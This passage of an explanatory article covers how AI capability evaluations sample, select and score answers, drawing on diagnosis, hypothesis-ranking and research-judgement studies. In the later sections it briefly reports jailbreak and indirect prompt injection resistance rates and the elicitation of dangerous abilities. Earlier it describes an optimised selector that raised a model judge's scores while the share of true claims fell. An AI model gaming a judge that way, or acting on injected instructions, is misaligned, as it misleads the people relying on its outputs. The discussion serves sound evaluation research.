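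An evaluator testing an ordinary model has no password to unlock hidden abilities and doesn't know what the model could do before training. Whether training taught the model something new is easiest to judge with facts, because training on questions about some books can't teach a model who wrote unrelated ones. If its answers about those other books improve, the training must have helped it use what it already knew, or perhaps guess better. Skills are harder to judge, because a method learned on one problem can work on many others.

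The number of examples is a clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn it into a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs in training. If a model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, its loss on that example is $-\log_2 p$ bits. An answer with a probability of one quarter costs two bits, and a certain one costs nothing. Excess description length (EDL) adds up the loss on each of $n$ training examples just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the loss the finished model would have on $n$ new examples:

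$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's loss on example $i$ after training on the earlier examples, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

For example, suppose two models start by guessing evenly among four options, and both answer every question correctly after training on 100 examples. The first gets everything right after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 2 = 10 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set, from a loss of two bits per question to zero, so its EDL is about 100 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model absorbed far less information from the examples, which suggests it already had most of the ability.

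EDL alone can't show whether training revealed an ability or taught it. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can sometimes remove a lot of uncertainty about the underlying rule, so a model might also learn a simple new rule very quickly. Training on random labels gives an EDL near zero too, because the model learns nothing that helps with new examples. Some of the early improvement in any task may come from learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues' results are proofs and toy models, and don't include a threshold in bits that separates revealing an ability from teaching it.

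A practical control is to take a comparable model known to lack the ability and train it on the same examples. If it improves just as quickly as the model under test, the examples are probably teaching the skill. If it barely improves while the model under test recovers after a handful of examples, that is good evidence that the tested model already had the ability.

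## Field studies of ranked diagnoses, hypotheses and research proposals

In the experiments so far, the evaluator could check an answer as soon as the model gave it, but doctors and scientists often have to wait. A doctor with a new patient writes a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, ranked by likelihood, and later tests may show which one was right. When a model writes such a list, the list is the candidate pool and its order is the selector. A correct diagnosis ranked fourth therefore counts as a selection failure, while one missing from the list counts as a generation failure.

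The share of ten-item lists that include the right diagnosis is not comparable with pass@10. A model writing a list avoids repeating itself, whereas separate samples often repeat the same answer.

### First on the list or somewhere on it

*Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* gives both figures for three models from 2023. Each wrote about ten possible diagnoses for each of 392 published cases, and physicians checked which entries were correct:

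| Model | Right diagnosis first | Lower on the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 214 (54.6%) | 126 (32.1%) | 52 (13.3%) |
| Bard | 123 (31.4%) | 146 (37.2%) | 123 (31.4%) |
| LLaMA2 | 90 (23.0%) | 124 (31.6%) | 178 (45.4%) |

LLaMA2 included the right diagnosis somewhere on its list in 214 cases, the same number in which GPT-4 ranked it first. Someone who compared these two figures would conclude that the models were equally good.

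GPT-4 and LLaMA2 listed the right diagnosis below first place in nearly the same number of cases. GPT-4's advantage came almost entirely from diagnoses that LLaMA2 never listed. As a result, when GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was lower on its list 71% of the time, compared with 41% for LLaMA2.

Specialists seem to make fewer ranking mistakes than language models. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review of research on diseases of the mouth and jaw, describes a study in which ChatGPT-4 listed a correct diagnosis in 80.2% of cases and specialists did so in 86.6%. The model put it first in 61.8% of cases and the specialists in 82.3%. So when the right diagnosis was on the list, the specialists ranked it first 95% of the time and the model 77% of the time. In another study it covers, the specialists' first choice was right more often, but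 a model prompted to reason step by step was more likely to have the right diagnosis among its first three.

A figure for how often the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list means little without the length of the list. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* asked each model for ten ranked diagnoses, five times per patient, which allows up to 50 different entries. Finding the right diagnosis among those 50 is a much weaker result than finding it among the first ten. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, a comparison of methods for rare diseases, avoided the problem by including only publications that reported how often the right diagnosis came first, which excluded one that reported only how often it was in the first three.

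### Keys that come from later care

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's medical record. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among the first three entries in 75%, so AMIE listed it fourth or lower in about 15% of cases.

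This key isn't fully independent of the model. The doctors received AMIE's list before they saw the patient, so it may have influenced some of the diagnoses they recorded. Eight weeks is long enough to reveal some mistakes, but many minor illnesses clear up without anyone confirming the diagnosis. Giving doctors the list for only a random half of the patients would show how much it affected the key.

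For rare diseases, the answer key may be only a hypothesis. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) gave their system, CaBot, 72 referral letters from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients whose doctors could not diagnose them. CaBot, running on GPT-5.4, named the specific diagnosis or responsible gene in 63.9% of cases and put the right diagnosis first in 48.6%.

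In 26 of these cases, the network had diagnosed the patient through its evaluation. CaBot named that diagnosis in 13 and put it first in 12. For the other 46 patients, the key was the diagnosis the network's specialists thought most likely after reading the records. CaBot named it in 33 cases but put it first in only 21. (The first-place counts add up to 33 of 72, or 45.8%. The overall figure of 48.6% seems to include two cases where only the broad category was right.) Twelve of the 13 apparent ordering mistakes therefore come from cases where the specialists could themselves be wrong. In the 26 cases diagnosed by evaluation, CaBot made one ordering mistake and missed the diagnosis 13 times.

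Some referral letters also mentioned the diagnosis, so CaBot may only have had to recognise it. In 26 cases where the letter did not mention it, CaBot named the specific diagnosis in eight and ranked it first in six.

### Ranking hypotheses by their probability

Scientific hypotheses are harder to grade than diagnoses, because a hypothesis can be reasonable and still fail. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, used the hypotheses of 1,323 published papers as their answer key. They mixed each one with 15 incorrect alternatives. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 20 billion parameters scored each candidate by the probability they assigned to its text, given the background and the research question. GPT-5 received all 16 candidates together and listed the five most plausible.

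The probability scores put the published hypothesis first about twice as often as GPT-5 did. The last column below shows what would happen if each method kept its first choice but picked the other four at random:

| Method | First choice right | Right one in first five | Same, with choices 2–5 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, average of seven models | 33.1% | 62.1% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 16.6% | 41.7% | 38.9% |
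| Random order | 6.3% | 31.3% | 31.3% |

When the first choice is wrong, the right hypothesis is one of the remaining 15, so four random picks would include it 27% of the time. That is enough to explain most of the improvement from one choice to five. GPT-5's second to fifth choices were barely better than random, even though its top-five accuracy was much higher than its top-one accuracy.

Rajwal and colleagues also tried a second score based on logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. It did about as well on average, with a first-choice accuracy of 32.8%, but varied much more between models. Its best result, 53.1%, came from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. They warn that this is the best of 14 combinations of model and score, picked after seeing the results.

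The paper reports that GPT-5 ranked the published hypothesis above a given alternative only 37.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. This is an artefact of the scoring, because GPT-5 ranked only five of the 16 candidates and the calculation gives every omitted hypothesis rank 16. Spreading the omitted hypotheses evenly over the remaining places would raise the figure to about 57%.

The probability scores' large lead may reflect writing style more than scientific merit. Experts wrote the published hypotheses, and the alternatives may read less fluently, as Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge. A language model would then give the published hypotheses higher probabilities for their wording alone. This could also explain why Zenn and Geiping, by contrast, found probability to be a poor guide among a model's own repeated answers, which all have the same style. A simple control would be to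 score the candidates without the background or the question. If the published hypotheses still scored highest, the scores would mostly be measuring style.

Some of GPT-5's results also look odd. For earth science papers, its five choices included the published hypothesis 18.5% of the time, well below the 31% expected by chance. Something about those candidates probably led it away from the published one. The study tested only one prompt and one judge model, so it doesn't show that prompted judges do worse in general.

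### Choosing among claims that can all be checked

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoided the problem of style by using hypotheses they could check against tables of measured results. NAS-Bench-201 covers every neural network in a small family of designs, and HPOBench covers 30,000 combinations of training settings. A model makes claims such as "this change to the network helps less when that connection is absent". Of the 1,740 possible claims about NAS-Bench-201, 198 are true.

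The aim is to find claims that are true but that other models doubt. Yang and Shi score a set of claims by

$$R = \sum_h (T_h - \pi_h)$$

where $T_h$ is 1 if claim $h$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $\pi_h$ is the probability of the claim according to a panel of other models, after a correction for the panel's past errors. A true claim that the panel considered 30% likely adds 0.7 to the score. A false claim that it considered 97% likely subtracts 0.97.

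Normally, Claude Sonnet wrote ten claims in one go. In the alternative, it drafted 30 and then chose ten in a separate step. Its instructions were to keep claims that it thought at least 55% likely but that other models would probably doubt. These are the average scores per set of ten on NAS-Bench-201:

| Method | $R$ |
|---|---|
| Ten claims written directly | 1.10 |
| Ten picked at random from the 30 drafts | 1.32 |
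| Ten chosen by Sonnet from the 30 drafts | 2.87 |
| Ten that the panel doubted most, from the 30 drafts | 3.42 |

Most of the gain came from the selection step, and writing more drafts helped very little by itself. The share of true claims also rose from 79% to 83%. Yang and Shi preregistered their tests, and the improvement over direct writing replicated in fresh runs.

The result is still fragile. Sonnet's 240 choices covered only 93 distinct claims, and leaving out the ten most influential claims removed almost all of the gain over the first set of direct runs. Avoiding one popular claim contributed most to the gain. That claim counted as false because the effect was 0.07 percentage points too small on one dataset. The gain was 1.77, and allowing for repeated claims widens its 90% confidence interval from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30. The advance tests confirmed the gain only for Sonnet and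 only on this benchmark.

Sonnet's choices were good, but it is unclear how it made them, and it doesn't seem to have followed its instructions. When Yang and Shi asked it separately how likely the claims were, it rated only 27% of those it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had discarded.

Yang and Shi also used an automatic optimiser to find a procedure that would score well with a model judge of novelty and quality. The judge's ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46–68% for the three models that generated claims. The new instructions excluded as too obvious the two kinds of claim that were most often true. This is a clear example of a selector doing harm while its own scores improve, though it comes from one procedure found in one optimisation run.

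### A selector trained on past results

Researchers can also train a selector directly on past results. In *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had five models propose methods for 12 scientific tasks, such as finding anomalies in data or planning the path of a spacecraft. They ran each proposal's code and recorded how well it worked. They then trained a language model on 40,733 of these results to score the best 5% of proposals above the rest, and tested it on 5,783 others.

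When the trained selector discarded the lower half of the new proposals, it kept 82% of the top 5%, whereas random selection would keep half of them. The selector did better than four kinds of prompted judge, including one that compared proposals in pairs over six rounds. Showing a judge four similar proposals with their results made no significant difference.

The selector is much better at throwing out weak proposals than at finding the best one. If 5% of all proposals are excellent and the selector keeps 82% of those while discarding half of the total, only about 8% of the proposals left are excellent, and someone still has to test them. The training data also came from the same 12 tasks, with an average of about 3,400 tested proposals for each. The selector therefore needs something like an answer key for thousands of earlier attempts, which scientists starting on a new problem don't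 have.

Xu and colleagues also changed how the models generated ideas, giving them only a partial description of the task on the theory that a full one leads them to familiar methods. With the same prompt, the mean utility of the top 1% of proposals was 0.571 with the partial description and 0.524 with the full one, where 1 is the best result any proposal achieved on the task. The standard errors were about 0.04, so this difference is less certain than the one between selectors. The improvement in originality was clearer.

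### Two tests of research judgement

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether models have good research judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts. Most models did no better than guessing.

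Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart.

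Expert agreement is the key here because nobody carried out the proposals. Anthropic, which published a summary of the study, says it looked for cases where people agree for this reason. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two experts each pick it with probability $p$, making independent mistakes. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.77 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.87$$

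The key would then be wrong for 13% of pairs, and a perfect judge would score only 87%. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time. As with Weaver's judges, any mistakes the experts share would make them less accurate than their agreement suggests.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that the experts had discussed their judgements and the models had not. The reply was that changing how much a model reasons is a more principled way to vary its effort. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48% to 60%. The objection is still a fair criticism of calling the 77% score "human", because that score describes experts after discussion on unusually clear pairs. With only 92 pairs, Fable 5's 60% is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

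Some of the models' errors had little to do with judging research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

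*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses experimental results as its answer key. It contains eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI processor. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the human reference, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

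Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two working on each task. The human reference for each task is the best of their attempts, chosen by final score, which is oracle selection. The model's figure is an average over six attempts per task, so the comparison favors the humans more than it appears to.

The two studies measure different abilities, so both results can be right. In TASTE, a model has to predict which idea experts will like, and it gets no feedback. In TasteVal, someone has already chosen the problem, and the model sees a score after each experiment, which helps it nearly as much as having the answer key would. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human reference. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts had not attempted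 the tasks without scoring.

They also ran a test closer to TASTE, in which models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that the last score would repeat and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This supports the view that choosing a problem and choosing an experiment are different skills. Carrying out both proposals in some of TASTE's pairs would test this view more directly and show whether the experts' preferences were right.

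### Whether judgement is the bottleneck

Rajwal and colleagues describe a common view in research on AI and science that models can already produce plausible hypotheses, and that the harder problem is deciding which are worth pursuing. Several results above fit this view. GPT-4 usually listed the right diagnosis when its first choice was wrong, and Sonnet's claims improved much more from selection than from extra drafts.

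Plausible ideas aren't necessarily good ones. When CaBot failed on diagnoses reached by evaluation, it was nearly always because it hadn't named the disease. In TasteVal, none of 540 model submissions contained a component new to the research literature. Jaffe and Sherburn also found none in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs, including experiments that had failed or that the system had rejected. By the $3/n$ rule, such ideas probably make up less than 0.2% of experiments like these, although experiments within a run aren't independent. None of the human experts' submissions contained a new component either, so these results aren't evidence that models have fewer original ideas than people do under the same conditions.

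Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports another negative result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models may have had no good ideas, or they may have had some and submitted others. Having the staff grade the ideas that the models considered and dropped would help show which is true.

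Better generation and better selection can also help in different ways. Xu and colleagues added each of their methods separately to an existing research system and tested it on a gene expression task. The new way of generating ideas mainly raised the final score, while the trained selector mainly helped the system reach a good score sooner. Using both worked best. It therefore seems too simple to call judgement the bottleneck for science as a whole, though it may be the bottleneck when a strong model diagnoses published cases, because the right answer is usually already on its list.

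### Good answers that are missing from the key

All of these comparisons depend on the key containing every good answer. If a model's first choice is a good answer that the key omits, the evaluator will wrongly record a selection failure when the keyed answer is lower on the list, or a generation failure when the keyed answer isn't on the list.

One remedy is to widen the key. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a strict accuracy, which requires an exact match with the true diagnosis, and a looser one, which also accepts other diagnoses that are reasonable for the case if the model ordered a relevant test. Reporting both shows how much the result depends on the key, but a wider key also makes a long list of diagnoses more likely to contain a match by luck.

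Experts can instead grade the answers without knowing where they came from. Brodeur and colleagues had three clinicians rate AMIE's lists and the doctors' lists this way, and found no significant difference in overall quality. Blind grading gives credit for a sensible list even when the final diagnosis was something else, but it brings back the problem of relying on expert opinion.

Published research is an especially incomplete key, because it records only what scientists chose to pursue. One of Rajwal and colleagues' 15 alternatives could be true even if no one has tested it. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* instead uses the rate at which papers gain citations as its key, partly because this rate favours practical improvements that many others can quickly use. A good idea would therefore score poorly if it belonged to a small field or took years to catch on.

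Testing ideas means nobody has to list the good ones in advance. Yang and Shi could check every possible claim only because their benchmarks cover a tiny, fully measured set of options. TasteVal can credit a method that nobody expected, as long as it follows the rules and raises the score. But it tests only the ideas that a model or an expert chooses to try, and an idea that needs more than 40 hours of computing to work counts as a failure.

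## How capability evaluations sample, choose and report, and how they should

Published evaluations of new models often include several attempts at each question, so evaluators could usually separate selection failures from generation failures, but most publish only an average score. That score depends on how many attempts the model had, who or what picked the answer, and how the evaluator counted refusals.

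### How developers and testers score models now

AI companies publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mostly reports averages. Unless otherwise stated, Anthropic ran the models at maximum reasoning effort with default sampling settings and averaged the scores over five trials (Digital Applied, 2026). Fable 5 scored 95.0% this way on SWE-bench Verified, according to Agentpedia.

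An average like this estimates pass@1, with no selector involved, so it can't show whether Fable 5 solves every task 95% of the time or always solves the same 95% of tasks. Anthropic could show which is closer to the truth by publishing the coverage from the same five trials.

Averaging scores over repeated runs reduces noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that scores from single runs of AI agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be due to chance. The research organisation Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and shows one standard error on either side of the mean.

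Independent testers also rely mainly on pass@1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company gives models between one and five attempts at each task, depending on the benchmark. For Terminal-Bench 4, it runs all 66 tasks three times and averages the results. For GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks about long professional documents, its main score is "All-pass", the share of 500 separate attempts that meet every grading criterion. Despite its name, this score doesn't measure whether a model succeeds consistently across attempts at the same task.

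OpenAI has published results for one attempt and for several on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figures in the first two columns, and the last column follows from them:

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Solved within four | Share of first-attempt failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 93% |
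| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 29% |

The oracle gaps are about the same size, at 11.2 and 12.8 points. But within four attempts, Astra solved nearly all of the tasks it had failed on the first, while Sol never solved most of the tasks it had failed. First-attempt scores alone would show that Astra was better, but not that the two models failed for different reasons.

Refusals can distort a score even more. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered whenever Fable 5 refused. With this fallback, the score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18%. Counting the refusals as failures reduced it to 55.56%, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the questions after Fable 5 refused. Neither score is a good measure of how much science Fable 5 knows, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one treats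 refusals as failures. Evaluators should count refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks ability or is poor at selecting answers.

When evaluators test for dangerous abilities, they try to draw out more than a model's ordinary performance, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods including better prompts, access to tools, and generating several candidate answers and choosing the best. A report needs to state whether the evaluator chose with the answer key, which measures coverage, or without it, which measures a selector. AISI mainly wants to avoid underestimating what skilled or malicious users could do. It cites research in which elicitation helped as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

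METR's (2024) guidelines recommend testing the version of a model and its supporting software that shows the highest capabilities. This is sensible for assessing risk, but picking the version by its score on the final test inflates that score. Suppose an evaluator tries ten versions, each with an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average, although every version's true success rate is 50%. METR also allows evaluators to choose versions by their results on a related benchmark, which avoids the problem.

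### Measuring whether a model is right every time

For routine work, it matters less whether a model can succeed than how often it fails. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the probability that all $k$ sampled answers are correct. If attempts are independent and the success rate is $\theta$, pass^k is $\theta^k$, so it falls with more attempts while coverage rises. For a pool of $n$ answers with $c$ correct ones, an unbiased estimate of pass^k is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. In the divisor example, with two correct answers among eight, pass^2 is 1/28, or 3.6%, while pass@2 is 13/28, or 46%. (pass^k is the same as G-Pass@k with the threshold set to 100%.)

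*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) uses this idea to test 18 models on questions that most people find easy. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and each family was developed from one original question. In one prompt, the model has to count how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

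The strict score, family pass^4, requires consistent success across repeated runs and related prompts. The lenient score, family pass@4, corresponds to coverage. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, the lenient score exceeded the strict score by 7.6 to 80.1 points.

For the best models, a small error rate is enough to explain most of this gap. If each of four independent answers is right 97% of the time, all four will be right only 89% of the time. This still matters to users, because someone who asks a model four such questions will fairly often get at least one wrong answer.

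It is harder to tell from the family scores why a model failed. Suppose a model always answers three of the prompts in a family correctly and always miscounts the objects in the fourth picture. It passes the lenient test and fails the strict one, just like a model that makes occasional mistakes on all four. But the miscounting model may have a capability gap on that picture, and asking it again won't help. Coverage on each prompt would distinguish the two models. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text, so some failures may well be gaps of this kind.

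Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the questions aren't a random sample of easy ones. Models probably have a lower error rate on easy questions in general than on these.

Press coverage has made the results sound worse than they are. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, which means it failed the strict test on about one in thirteen families. The leading models had a pass@1 of at least 96%, so Astra got at most about one answer in 25 wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports the 92.4% score but infers from it that Astra still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong.

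OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a similar measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help that it should refuse. OpenAI gave an automated attacker $n$ attempts and counted the model as successful only if it avoided unsafe assistance in all of them. One minus this score is the attacker's coverage, so the same results can be used by a company that wants reliable refusals and by an attacker who needs only one success.

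Average scores can obscure how much the number of attempts matters. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model. If the attacks were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98% against the previous model. These figures are rough because real attacks vary in strength, but 19% gives a better idea of the remaining risk than 99.79% does.

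### Estimating successes too rare to observe

An evaluator can't keep sampling until an agent solves a task if each attempt takes hours and only one in ten thousand succeeds. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate the success rate on such tasks. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that agents solved often enough for the researchers to measure the real rate too.

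The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as if it had completed the earlier ones, measures its success rate there, and multiplies the rates to estimate its success rate on the whole task. For example, if an agent completes each of two stages 5% of the time, it completes the whole task one time in 400. In 100 full attempts, only about five would reach the second stage. Running each stage 100 times instead takes about the same resources, but the variance of the estimate is roughly a tenth as large.

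When the agent can't complete a stage, the evaluator can use expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes $N$ candidate actions, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to help. The agent takes that action, and the process repeats until the agent finishes or runs out of steps. Because the expert selects every action, the agent can complete a task that it would almost never complete alone.

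The evaluator then has to correct for the expert's help. If the expert picks the option at position $i_j$ on the list at step $j$, the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is

$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of steps. Suppose the task takes three steps and the expert picks the first, third and second options. The estimate is $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{12}\times\frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{144}$, or 0.7%. The formula comes from information theory. It treats a choice at position $i$ as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help, so choices further down the list count as more help, and every bit halves the estimate.

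The trouble is that even a choice at the top of the list halves the estimate. Højmark and colleagues included a trivial task in which the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on for eight steps. The agent succeeded in 96% of its unaided runs, but the formula put its success rate at 0.4%, which is what eight choices at the top of the list would give ($1/2^8$). The method gave too low an estimate for all ten tasks, including these five:

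| Task | Real success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Modifying a script twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The bias is even clearer because Højmark and colleagues left failed expert-guided runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates. They used only three guided runs per task, so individual figures are rough, but noise can't explain such large errors, all in the same direction.

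Recalibration cannot correct the formula's estimates. Adding a trivial last step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", barely changes the real success rate but at least halves the estimate. With enough trivial steps, an easy task gets the same estimate as a hard one, so no recalibration can convert that estimate into the right rate for both.

A better correction would use the share of options that would have worked. If the expert marks 15 of 16 options as helpful, the estimate should fall by about 6% at that step, not by half. The agent would then take one of the marked options at random, and the evaluator would multiply the shares over all steps. The product estimates the agent's chance of succeeding by a route the expert approves of, so it can still miss successes by routes the expert doesn't recognise. The expert would also have to read every option, making an already slow method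 slower.

The milestone method was much more accurate, but it also tended to underestimate success rates. It worked well when Højmark and colleagues required agents to submit every intermediate result in the right order. When they graded only the final answer, the real success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks. Agents often reached the right answer without following the planned stages, and the method doesn't count those successes.

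This matters most when every stage fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a task from Phuong and colleagues' study in which an agent had to implement a research paper. Two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of the four stages. From these forty failures, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task.

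That limit assumes, before the test, that the success rates at the four stages are unrelated. By the same method, ten failures at a single stage are compatible with a success rate of up to about 28%. If all four rates were that high, the agent would complete the task about once in 150 attempts. The calculated limit is much lower because four unrelated rates are unlikely to all be near their limits. But a model that is better than it looks at one stage of a programming task is probably better than it looks at the others too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also notes that the prepared starting points may differ from the situations an agent reaches on its own. In a safety evaluation, underestimating rare successes is more dangerous than overestimating them, and this method tends to underestimate them.

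### What should count as capability

Suppose a system returns the right answer to 40% of questions, but generates it in at least one of its samples for 58%. Some evaluators would report 58% as a cautious upper estimate of its capability. They argue that a user may be able to check the samples, and that further training may make rare correct answers common. Others would count only the 40%, because that is what people get from the system when they have no answer key.

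The case for coverage is strongest when success is easy to check. For example, an attacker who wants a program that exploits a software flaw can run each attempt on a private copy of the software and see whether it works. If the model succeeds 5% of the time and each attempt costs $10, fifty attempts cost $500 and have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. Reporting a capability of 5% would badly understate the risk. But coverage is only as reliable as the check, and it assumes that failures are harmless. An attacker with no private copy would have to try each program on the real target, and might be caught after the first few failures.

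Suppose someone who has lost a court case asks a model for the deadline to appeal. In ten attempts, the model gives the right date three times and the same wrong date five times. The right date is among the attempts, but that doesn't help the user, because a vote across them would return the wrong one. The user might discover the mistake only after the deadline had passed. An evaluation of this use should count only the answer that the system returns.

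A lawyer could easily check those dates, so whether an answer is easy to check depends on who is using the model. AISI takes this into account when it models malicious actors with different amounts of computing power and different skill at writing prompts and assessing results. An evaluation could similarly use a different selector for each kind of user. It would use the answer the system returns to represent a novice, and have an expert choose from the samples without seeing the key to represent an expert. Coverage would represent someone who can test every sample.

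The argument about later training applies even when users can't check the answers, because a model that occasionally gives the right date is a better candidate for reinforcement learning than one that never does. But Yang found that such training can also make a rare correct answer disappear. Coverage is evidence about what the model might soon do, so an evaluator should report it as a forecast, separately from what the model does now.

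Calling coverage an "upper estimate" is also risky, because coverage limits only how well a selector can do with the samples already drawn, and the model may be capable of more. To rule out a dangerous ability, an evaluator also has to test whether more attempts, a better prompt or a new tool would produce answers that the original samples lacked.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one number for different purposes. *AI Agents That Matter* similarly criticizes agent benchmarks for often failing to separate the needs of model developers from those of people who build products with the models. A model developer may want to know whether a model's samples include a correct answer to reinforce, while a company that sells legal software needs to know what its customers will see. Evaluators can meet both needs by reporting several figures and stating in advance which one they will use for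 a decision.

### A protocol for evaluators

An evaluation would support all these uses if it followed seven steps:

1. Before the test, fix the number of attempts, $k$, along with the prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, tools, time and length limits, grader and selector. These choices can change the result a great deal. Digital Applied reports that models in the Fable 5 family went from about 11.5% on FrontierCode Diamond, a coding benchmark, at low reasoning effort to 30.9% at maximum effort. An evaluator who chooses $k$ after seeing the results can also pick whichever value suits the conclusion.

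2. Make all $k$ attempts at every task and grade them all, even after one succeeds. Record refusals, technical errors and answers that ran out of space separately from wrong answers, but keep them in the total. Otherwise a model could improve its score by failing to finish hard tasks.

3. Report pass@1, the selector's accuracy and coverage, each with a confidence interval. Estimate pass@1 from all the attempts, and calculate the intervals by resampling whole tasks rather than single attempts. If people will use the model for routine work, add pass^k, which needs no new samples.

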